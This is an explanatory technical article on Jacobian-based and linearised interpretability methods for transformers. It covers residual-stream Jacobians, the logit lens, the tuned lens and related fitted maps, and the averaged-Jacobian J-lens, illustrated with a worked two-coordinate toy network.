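# Jacobian and linearised methods for tracing information through transformer layers

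## Hidden states, layers and derivatives

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It processes the text in a series of layers. Between the first and last layers, it holds its partial results as long lists of numbers called hidden states. The model computes these numbers for each text using weights it learned in training, and no engineer decides what any of them represents. Jacobian and linearised methods help researchers interpret hidden states by replacing the layers between a hidden state and some later point, usually the model's output, with a single matrix. Researchers can use the matrix to turn a state from halfway through the network into a ranked list of words, or to find which earlier quantities a later one depends on.

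### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token occupies one position. It then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Each position has one vector, which passes through the layers in order. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 entries.

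Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for this vector. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so what one layer adds stays there until another layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this: a few neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which could clear space in the stream. They also point out that the axes of the stream have no special status, because rotating the stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect any single entry of the vector to mean something on its own, so researchers look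 for meaning in directions instead.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. To update a position, an attention head computes weights only for that position and earlier ones. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a fixed matrix, then adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream. The weights come from comparing the vectors with one another, so they change with the text.

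The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feedforward block"), which works at one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each number in the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the update. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the numbers between the two multiplications, called neurons, as pattern detectors that each measure how well the state matches one pattern and add one fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value.

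Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example of an attention head and a neuron working together. A model has to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two, though neither token would have been enough alone, and raises the score of "Prize".

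After the last layer, the model normalises the vector. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and rescales each entry by a learned factor. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a fixed matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. RMSNorm's division scales all the logits by the same factor, so it changes how confident the prediction is but not how the tokens rank.

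Because the unembedding is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum with one term for each attention head, each MLP and the embedding, if they treat the normalisation divisor as a constant. This sum includes only direct contributions. The head that copied "Nobel" adds almost nothing directly to the logit of "Prize" but affects it through the neuron above. Capturing such indirect effects requires a derivative.

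### The Jacobian of a stack of layers

Let h be the state at some layer and F the function that the remaining layers compute, so that F(h) is the final state. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F: the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j changes. For a small change δ,

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ.

This first-order approximation keeps the part of the response proportional to δ and drops everything that shrinks faster than δ. J depends on the point h, so a different prompt gives a different matrix.

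With several positions there is one such matrix for each pair. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, starts from the derivative of the final state at position t′ with respect to the state at position t in an earlier layer, where t′ is the same position or a later one. For Llama 3.1 8B each of these matrices has almost 17 million entries. (The paper goes on to average them over many texts.)

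The additive design of the residual stream gives the Jacobian a simple form. Number the blocks above the state from 1 to n. Block k turns its input h into h + fₖ(h), so its own Jacobian is I + Dₖ, where I is the identity matrix and Dₖ is the derivative of the update fₖ at the state that reaches that block. The chain rule multiplies these together, with the latest block on the left:

J = (I + Dₙ) ⋯ (I + D₂)(I + D₁).

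For two blocks, the product expands to I + D₁ + D₂ + D₂D₁. Each term corresponds to one route a small change can take: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, or through the first and then the second. Elhage and colleagues expand whole attention-only networks into paths in the same way. Thirty-two blocks give more than four billion routes, too many to list in practice, but the product sums them all.

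*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measures how much of J comes from the identity and how much from the blocks, using exact per-layer Jacobians for three models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the blocks' contribution D relative to the whole matrix I + D fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. Leaving a state unchanged would therefore approximate an early layer poorly and a late layer better.

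Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the matrices together and calculated the product's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry appreciable weight. It was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers, out of 4,096. To first order, a small change to the earliest state therefore has almost no effect on the final one unless it has a component along one of a handful of directions. Training causes most of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the effective rank of the full product was about 326 before training and about 42 at the end of pretraining. However, each matrix describes a single residual-stream vector, so these figures do not measure what attention carries from one position to another.

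A backward pass computes J one row at a time, which avoids the heavy computation of multiplying n large matrices together. To get row i, the pass starts with a row vector that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, multiplies it by the last factor, then multiplies the result by the factor before that, and continues down to the layer of interest. Each step produces a vector, so the pass never has to hold a full matrix. This is the backpropagation used to train neural networks. According to the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, it takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function once. The main drawback is memory use, since the pass needs the intermediate values of every layer it goes through.

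Computing the full Jacobian takes one reverse-mode pass per row (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). Each pass typically takes two to three times as much computation as the original function (*Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, 2015), so a full Jacobian for a 4,096-entry state takes about as much as 8,000 to 12,000 ordinary runs of the same layers. Researchers often need only one row. Starting the pass from a token's row of the unembedding, instead of a row of zeros with a single 1, gives the direction in the earlier state that raises that token's score fastest, ignoring normalisation. The same pass also gives the corresponding direction for every layer and every earlier position along the way.

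### A network with two coordinates

A toy network makes all this easy to check by hand. Its state has two coordinates, h1 and h2. The unembedding reads the score of token A from the first coordinate and the score of token B from the second, and there is no normalisation. Between the state and the output sits one block, which adds

(−relu(h1), relu(h1)),

where relu(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The block is an MLP with a single neuron. When h1 is positive, the neuron wipes out the first coordinate and adds the same amount to the second.

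Start from h = (2, 0). The block adds (−2, 2), the final state is (0, 2), and the network outputs B.

Near this point relu(h1) has slope 1, so the derivative of the update, D, has first row (−1, 0) and second row (1, 0). Adding the identity gives the Jacobian:

| | Change in h1 | Change in h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the score of A | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on the score of B | 1 | 1 |

The top row is zero because any A in the state disappears before the output, and h2 never feeds into A. The bottom row shows that increasing h1 or h2 raises B by the same amount, h1 through the neuron and h2 directly. Raising h1 from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.1 to B and nothing to A, which matches the matrix.

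A larger change breaks the approximation. If h1 moves from 2 to −1, the Jacobian at (2, 0) predicts a final state of (0, −1), with A on top. In fact, the neuron switches off and the block adds nothing, so the final state is (−1, 0), with B on top. The Jacobian is accurate for small changes around (2, 0) but gives the wrong ranking three units away. Where h1 is negative, the correct Jacobian is the identity.

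Another limitation is that multiplying the Jacobian by a whole state does not usually give the true output. It does in the toy network, where J times (2, 0) gives exactly (0, 2), because on the positive side this network only rescales and adds. But for x², the slope at x = 3 is 6, and 6 times 3 is 18, while the true value is 9. Transformers have attention weights, normalisation and curved activation functions, and *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that for this reason the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce a language model's output even at the input where it was computed. A derivative describes responses to small changes. Applying it to an entire hidden state, as a lens built on the averaged Jacobian does, is an extra assumption that needs its own evidence.

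### Directions, features and interventions

In the toy model, each concept has its own coordinate, but real models seem to use directions that don't line up with any single coordinate, and probably more of them than the stream has dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) state the working hypotheses that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations and that it fits in extra concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles. What a learned concept is algebraically is still an open question, which Levine (2026) poses to mathematicians in *Math for AI safety*.

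If the hypotheses hold, one can try to recover the directions by dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary, under a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Each dictionary vector is a feature direction, and its weight on a given token is the feature's activation. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, but the researchers say they lack a rigorous test of whether the features match the model's own computation.

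Finding a direction does not establish that the model uses it, so researchers test this by intervening. In an ablation, they remove a component or a direction, let the run continue, and measure what changes. In the toy example, setting h1 to zero turns (2, 0) into (0, 0), and the score of B drops from 2 to 0. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that setting values to zero usually puts the network in a condition that did not occur in training, and many experiments substitute an average value instead, which is called mean ablation. If h1 averages 1 over many texts, mean ablation lowers the score of B only to 1, so the size of an ablation effect depends on the replacement value.

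Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves an activation, for example the output of one MLP, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of that MLP's own and checks whether the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer locates where the model handles the landmark. Patching from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where it handles the language, because patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts.

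The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. To test whether activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, researchers copy them from a prompt that produces it into one that does not. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activations are necessary. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, corrupting only one has no visible effect. Language models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later components compensated for about 70 per cent of what an ablation had removed, so a component may be important even if ablating it has only a modest effect.

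### Two questions about a hidden state

Ferrando and colleagues divide interpretability methods into those that decode what a representation holds and those that locate what was responsible for a prediction. The two are easy to confuse because both use the same matrices.

For the toy state (2, 0), the logit lens applies the unembedding directly and gives A. Multiplying the state by the Jacobian first gives B. Both methods rank the possible outputs from the same two numbers, but the logit lens describes the state in the output's coordinates, while the Jacobian method describes what the remaining block will turn it into. Neither method is a causal test. The ablation is, and it shows that B gets no score without h1.

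If the toy model had a third coordinate that encoded whether the text is in French, but neither the block nor the unembedding used it, a researcher could decode the language perfectly from the state, yet erasing the coordinate would not change the output. Conversely, in the "Nobel Peace" example, the prediction of "Prize" depends on "Nobel", but "Nobel" cannot be decoded from the state at "Peace" before the attention head runs, because that state does not yet contain any information about it.

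## Reading a hidden state with the output matrix or a trained map

The way to decode a hidden state with the least computation is to treat it as if it had already reached the end of the network. A researcher takes the state from a middle layer, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it, and looks at which tokens score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist named this method the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In 2023 two groups independently added fitted maps to replace the skipped layers. The better-known version is the tuned lens. Both ideas predate the averaged Jacobian. Researchers still use the logit lens for quick inspection, and trained lenses for tasks such as spotting unusual inputs.

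### The logit lens

For a state h, with W_U for the unembedding,

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Reading a hidden state with the output matrix amounts to setting the updates from all the remaining layers to zero. The method needs no training and takes one matrix multiplication per state.

nostalgebraist tried it on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. In the earliest layers the top token was sometimes nonsense. Higher up it tended to be the right part of speech, and the model's eventual prediction was often near the top of the list long before the last layer. After "an aut", for example, the lens gave "oreceptor" at first and settled on the correct "oregressive" later. After "model with 175" it gave "million" before moving to a comma, which was the model's actual (and wrong) prediction. The right word was "billion".

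These readings assume that every layer stores its information in the coordinates of the final layer, but a network doesn't have to do this. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate the vector at every layer, compensate in the next layer's weights, and produce the same output as GPT-2, while the logit lens showed gibberish. Shared coordinates are still plausible for two reasons. Each layer adds to the stream, so it can leave most of the vector unchanged without having to learn to copy it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Even so, each new model has to be checked.

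The logit lens can predict the wrong output even when the coordinates are shared. It does so in the toy network, giving A instead of B, because it leaves out the block between the hidden state and the output.

In a similar case, GPT-2 reads a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. It correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the readout only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stays unusually high in the readouts, and nostalgebraist suggests that the model may copy rare words from there. The readouts at the position of the prediction alone would not have shown this.

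### Where the logit lens fails

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports several models on which the logit lens barely works. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a variant that also runs the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The words read from a hidden state may therefore describe the next word in one model but the current word in another.

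They also measured the lens's bias towards particular tokens. They averaged each vocabulary token's probability over many texts, once with the lens and once with the model's real output, and compared the two averages using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. A token near the top of a mid-layer readout may therefore be there for almost any text, so running the lens on unrelated prompts is a useful check before treating that token as meaningful.

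The logit lens also does poorly in early layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, on five families of questions with one-token answers, such as simple sums and capital cities. The logit lens never ranked the right answer first from layer 0 to layer 15, and its accuracy rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. A small nonlinear network trained to decode the answers did far better in early layers. At layer 5 it got 91 per cent of the sequence questions right (for instance, which day follows "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"). Billa concludes that the answer is already present in a form that the unembedding cannot read. That may be right, but the decoder was trained on correct answers and could be computing some of them itself from the question.

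### The tuned lens and other fitted maps

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two properties of the skipped layers. Their updates do not average to zero, so leaving them out shifts every readout in the same direction. The coordinates also drift with depth, and a few entries of the vector have very large variance in some layers but not in others. The tuned lens adds a constant vector b to correct the shift and a square matrix A to correct the drift:

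tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)).

A matrix plus a constant is called an affine map, and each layer gets its own. Training starts from A = I and b = 0, which is the logit lens, and adjusts both to reduce

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over all vocabulary tokens v, p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's. The loss is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the lens gives little probability to a token that the model favours. Because the target is the model's own output, the lens gains nothing from finding a correct answer that the model will miss. The researchers used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

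Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens in every model family they tried, up to 20 billion parameters, and removed most of the token bias. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. To test whether the lens relied on information that the model uses, they found the directions with the most influence on the lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and ablated each one in the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that affected the lens's output also affected the model's. This is good evidence that the lens draws on information the model uses, but it leaves open whether the lens's top token describes what the layer has computed so far.

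The toy network shows why that question matters. A matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no constant, gives the exact output whenever h1 is positive, so it correctly decodes (2, 0) as B. A lens that keeps A = I and adds the constant (0, 5) also decodes (2, 0) as B, since it turns (2, 0) into (2, 5). If most training texts end in B, the constant alone gives a fairly low loss. But this lens would also turn (−1, −3) into (−1, 2) and decode it as B, although the network outputs A.

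Din and colleagues, in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), developed a similar method at the same time as the tuned lens. They fit a linear map from one layer to another, so the shortcut can stop at a later hidden state as well as at the output. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, place these methods in one taxonomy, together with the future lens, which forecasts tokens further ahead, and the attention lens, which decodes single attention heads. The main differences are in what each lens decodes and where its map comes from:

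| Lens | Decodes | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Residual stream | Identity, no training |
| Tuned lens | Residual stream | Trained matrix and constant for each layer |
| Linear shortcut | Residual stream | Fitted matrix from one layer to another |
| Future lens | Residual stream | Trained matrix and constant for each distance ahead |
| Attention lens | Attention-head outputs | Trained map straight to the vocabulary |
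| Jacobian lens | Residual stream | Averaged derivative, no training |

### Skipping ahead to the answer

The tuned lens's training objective can hide the intermediate steps of a computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, which requires the model to identify Mars and then recall that it is red. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38 per cent depth onwards, with "Mars" only lower in the ranking, if it appears at all. The logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58 per cent depth, then "Mars", and then "red".

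The difference comes from the training loss. Suppose a state at 40 per cent depth encodes Mars strongly and also carries a hint that the answer will be a colour. A readout that ranks "Mars" first would score badly because the model is not going to output "Mars", while one that ranks a likely colour first would score well. Training therefore pushes the lens to use any early clues that predict the output and to give less weight to intermediate concepts such as Mars. Anthropic's researchers think the lens detects what kind of token is coming and then gives the most likely token of that kind at every later layer. If so, a readout of "red" at 38 per cent depth is not evidence that the model has computed the answer by then.

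The same thing happened on other prompts. The tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence on a protein prompt and whitespace on a poetry prompt. It also recovered fewer known intermediates than the logit lens on six sets of prompts. The researchers chose the individual examples to illustrate the problem and were comparing the tuned lens with their own method. Still, the behaviour follows directly from what the lens is trained to do, so I would be surprised if it were peculiar to Claude.

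The tuned lens has a further problem in roughly the first third of the network. Its matrix is close to the identity there, and its direction for a given token has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's direction for the same token. Removing the constant b almost eliminated the difference between the two lenses' readouts, so the tuned lens's advantage at these depths comes almost entirely from a vector that is the same for every input, like the constant (0, 5) in the toy example.

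A constant that shifts every readout towards the tokens a model predicts most often would reduce both the prediction error and the token bias that Belrose and colleagues measured. An improvement on those two measures in an early layer therefore does not show that the lens has decoded anything from the state.

### Trained lenses in 2026

None of this matters much when the goal is to forecast the output or to notice that the forecast is changing unusually across layers. Belrose and colleagues recorded how the tuned lens's predictions changed from layer to layer on ordinary multiple-choice prompts, then used standard outlier detection to flag prompts with an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler baseline using the hidden states of one middle layer did about as well on most tasks, so the lens may not be necessary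 for this.

Trained lenses have been hard to use on larger models because each layer needs a full matrix, whose size grows with the square of the state's width. Pettyjohn and colleagues replace this matrix with the identity plus the product of two thin matrices, which limits the correction to 64 directions. They also compute the loss on a subset of the vocabulary to save memory. They trained 482 of these lenses on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, covering the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Together the lenses have 509 million parameters, compared with 5.4 billion for an ordinary tuned lens with one matrix per layer. On the five tasks where detection had worked best, the new lenses matched the earlier results. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the logit lens scored 0.68.

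In one check on GPT-2 Small, they compared an ordinary tuned lens with their own version, which had the same number of parameters. The average losses were almost identical, at 0.543 and 0.539, but the two lenses ranked the same token first only 79 per cent of the time. With the smaller 64-direction version, agreement fell to 70 per cent on average and 57 per cent at the first layer. Different maps can predict the output about equally well, so the top token at a middle layer depends partly on how the lens was trained.

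Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that a readout can be a poor guide to where to intervene. In Llama 3 8B, they ranked types of component by how many toxic words their readouts contained, and again by how much toxicity fell when they subtracted a toxic direction from that type of component. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. MLP outputs had the fewest toxic words in their readouts, but modifying them reduced toxicity the most.

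Billa tested the choice of lens on a related problem, namely where to add a steering vector. This is a direction added to the hidden state to push the model towards a particular answer. Here it was the average state on prompts with that answer minus the average state on the others. Billa measured the effect at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, then checked how much of the best effect one would get by steering at the layer where each lens was most accurate:

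| Question family | Logit lens's layer | Tuned lens's layer |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequence | 100% | 47% |
| Word transformation | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

The logit lens does better in four of the five families. It failed only on geography, where it chose the very last layer, and when Billa excluded that layer, the lens found the best one there too. It does well because a steering vector of this kind works when the unembedding maps it to the target word, which is what the logit lens tests. The tuned lens can detect an answer a few layers earlier, in coordinates that its own matrix must translate before unembedding, so Billa prefers it for finding when an answer first becomes readable. These results are consistent with Anthropic's criticism, because the concept in these tests is the next token and there is no intermediate concept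 to skip.

I don't put much weight on the size of the logit lens's lead. The comparison covers one small model, and two of the steering vectors came from only three and four prompts with the target answer, respectively. Always steering at the second-to-last layer, without a lens, achieved 79 to 100 per cent of the best effect.

The logit lens is still commonly used in model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model with its original to find out what the extra training changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a method that averages the difference between the two models' hidden states on ordinary text and uses the logit lens to turn that difference into words. Anthropic's researchers still recommend the logit lens as a practical tool because, in the upper layers, it shows much of the same content as their Jacobian lens and doesn't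 need to be fitted.

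## The averaged Jacobian as a lens

Training a lens to match the model's output favours the final answer over the steps that lead to it. A Jacobian is computed from the model's own derivatives, so it has no such training target, but it describes only one prompt. Averaging a layer's Jacobians over many prompts gives one matrix that researchers can apply to any hidden state at that layer. In 2023, researchers averaged Jacobians for one type of fact at a time. In July 2026, Anthropic extended the idea to general text and called the result the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

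### One map per relation

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is "plays the instrument", and the object is "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject in a middle layer, and let o be the final state from which the model predicts the object. The researchers approximate the computation between them with an affine map:

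o ≈ βWs + b.

W is the mean of the Jacobian ∂o/∂s over eight examples of the relation, and b is the mean of the remainder, o − Ws. The Jacobian underestimates how far the output moves, so the factor β makes the map steeper. The researchers link this underestimate to the model's normalisation steps. They set β once per model, at 2.25 for the open model GPT-J. When they computed the Jacobian for one example, they put the other seven in the prompt as solved cases to make the model more likely to answer with the right kind of object.

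They tested the method on 47 relations covering facts, common sense, grammar and social biases, using only questions that the model answered correctly. For 48 per cent of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. The map outperformed the logit lens, a constant shift and a linear regression on the same eight examples. The regression had little data because each example gave it only one input and one output, whereas a Jacobian gives the response to a small change in each of the state's thousands of coordinates.

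Every linear method did poorly on some other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear map from the subject's hidden state matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. Results were worst for relations whose objects are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

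The researchers also run the map backwards to test whether it describes something the model uses. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they subtract the final state for Davis from the final state for a guitarist and use an approximate inverse of W to convert the difference into a change in s. They then add that change to s and let the model continue. These edits tended to work on the same relations where the map predicted the model's answers well, with a correlation of 0.84. However, they had tuned each relation's settings for the edits, and the correlation was weaker when they tuned for prediction instead.

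Hernandez and colleagues also use each relation's map as a lens, which they call the attribute lens. They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence a third time. The model ranked the true answer first in 2 per cent of 11,891 such prompts. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54 per cent. However, the lens can only find answers for relations that a researcher has chosen beforehand.

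### The definition of the J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, removes the need to choose a relation. For each layer ℓ, it defines the matrix

J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, source positions t and target positions t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same position or a later one. The readout replaces all the layers after ℓ with this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

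J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens. Unlike the attribute lens and the tuned lens, the J-lens has no constant vector, so it cannot shift every readout towards the tokens the model predicts most often. It also doesn't need β, because without a constant vector the normalisation cancels any positive scaling of J_ℓ.

Averaging the Jacobian over prompts separates a concept from its use in a particular text. Suppose a direction in the hidden state encodes Mars. In a prompt about the planet's colour, a small increase along that direction may mostly raise the score of "red", while in a prompt about its moons it may raise the score of "Phobos". Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes these prompt-specific effects with the model's general tendency to output "Mars", and that averaging over many prompts keeps the general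 part.

Averaging over source positions gives a single matrix that can be used anywhere in a text. A layer's derivatives differ between the middle of a word, a comma and the end of a question, but if each type of position had its own matrix, readouts from different types of position would not be comparable. Petrowitsch and colleagues use an intermediate variant that sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster.

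The target positions include later tokens because a hidden state often affects what the model writes later. In the "Nobel Peace" example, the state at "Nobel" helps raise the score of "Prize" one position later, an effect that a derivative limited to t′ = t would miss. Anthropic describes the aim as finding states that could influence what Claude might say if asked, even if they do not affect the current word.

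The J-lens averages derivatives of the final residual stream before applying the normalisation and unembedding. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses the lens to study AI agents, notes that averaging the derivatives of the logits instead would give a different result, because the derivative of the normalisation depends on the context.

### Computing the matrix

Anthropic's default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. Each sequence has 8,256 pairs of a source position and an equal or later target, so the average covers about eight million Jacobians. Computing them separately would be far too expensive. The published algorithm avoids this by handling all the targets at once:

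1. Run the model on one sequence and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick a coordinate i of the target layer. Start a backward pass with a 1 in coordinate i at every position and zeros everywhere else.
3. Collect the row vector that arrives at each earlier layer ℓ and position t. It is the derivative of coordinate i, summed over all target positions, with respect to h_ℓ,t. Targets before t contribute nothing, because attention never carries information backwards.
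4. Average these vectors over t to get row i of the sequence's matrix for layer ℓ.
5. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the matrices over all the sequences.

This procedure sums over target positions, while the definition averages over them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to Mamba, a different type of language model, uses the sum in its formula. If all sequences have the same length, the difference is a constant factor. With 128 positions, the sum divided by the number of sources is 64.5 times the mean over all pairs, and the normalisation cancels that factor. If sequence lengths vary, the factor varies too, so the summed version gives longer sequences more weight. Averaging over each source's own targets first would be a third calculation, since a source near the end has few targets and each of them would count for more.

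On Sonnet 4.5, the target in step 2 is the penultimate layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts, possibly because that layer specialises in adjusting the next-token probabilities. Other implementation errors are easy to miss. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of published matrices, documents four failed attempts to reproduce an existing lens, all of which gave plausible output. In one, the code recorded the state entering each block instead of the one leaving it. The resulting matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one, so the difference could pass for sampling noise. The final version also leaves out the first four positions and the last one, which can affect only itself and would add a spurious near-identity term.

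One safeguard is to compare the Jacobian with the effect of actual small changes to the hidden state. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation for four small Qwen and Gemma models, made this comparison, and the two agreed to within about 1 to 2 per cent. This confirms that the code computes the derivative correctly, but not that the words in the readout are meaningful.

The number of passes grows with the width of the model. For Inkling, an open model with 6,144 entries in its residual stream, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* used 96 batches of 64 coordinates for each sequence. One sequence took about 526 seconds on a machine with eight H200 GPUs, and 250 sequences took 18.6 hours on two such machines. A lens doesn't need the full 1,000 sequences, and the documentation for *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, describes about 100 as usable.

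Replacing the individual coordinates with random combinations of them takes less computation. Let r be a vector whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random. A backward pass that starts from r gives the row vector rᵀJ, and multiplying it on the left by r gives the matrix rrᵀJ. The diagonal entries of rrᵀ are all 1 and the others average to zero over many draws, so the mean of these matrices approaches J. *jspace-lenses* provides a lens for Llama 3.1 8B made with an estimator of this family, called a Hutchinson estimator. The estimator used 32 random projections per prompt instead of 4,096 coordinates, or 128 times fewer. The companion lens for Qwen2.5-7B also used 32, for a model of width 3,584.

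This saving adds noise. If every prompt had fresh, independent vectors of this kind, 1,000 prompts would give 32,000 draws, and the typical error of the whole 4,096-dimensional matrix would be at least 36 per cent of its size. A single token's score would be affected much less, because the error is spread across thousands of directions. If the Jacobian were the same on every prompt, the error would change the cosine between the transported state and a given token's unembedding row by only about 0.006. Strong readouts should therefore survive, but tokens with nearly equal scores might change order. The published files do not include a comparison with an exact fit, so it would be sensible to run one before relying on small differences in rank.

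### The toy network, averaged

The two-coordinate network from earlier shows how the average depends on the texts. Its Jacobian has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) when the neuron is active and is the identity when it is not. If the neuron is active in 80 per cent of contexts, J is 0.8 times the first matrix plus 0.2 times the second. The table gives the result for this case and two others, with the readout for the state (2, 0):

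| Neuron active | First row of J | Second row of J | J times (2, 0) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.2, 0) | (0.8, 1) | (0.4, 1.6) | B |
| 50% | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | Tie |
| 20% | (0.8, 0) | (0.2, 1) | (1.6, 0.4) | A |

The network outputs B for (2, 0) in all three cases. The lens matches it only if the neuron is usually active in the texts used for the average. Even in the 80 per cent case, the lens is wrong about (−1, 0), a state in which the neuron is inactive. The readout is (−0.2, −0.8), which ranks A first, but the network leaves (−1, 0) unchanged and outputs B. An averaged Jacobian describes what the remaining layers typically do with a direction, so it can be wrong about a prompt on which they do something else.

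*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens and the J-lens to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens first gives "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens gives "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, then gives "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The averaged matrix therefore made the animal readable about five layers earlier, though one prompt cannot establish how often this happens.

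### Averaging derivatives and fitting a line

At first sight, averaging derivatives has nothing in common with the fitted maps of the previous section. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that under certain conditions the two coincide. Let f(h) be the average final state over the current and future positions, treated as a function of the hidden state h alone. If h follows a normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

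mean of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

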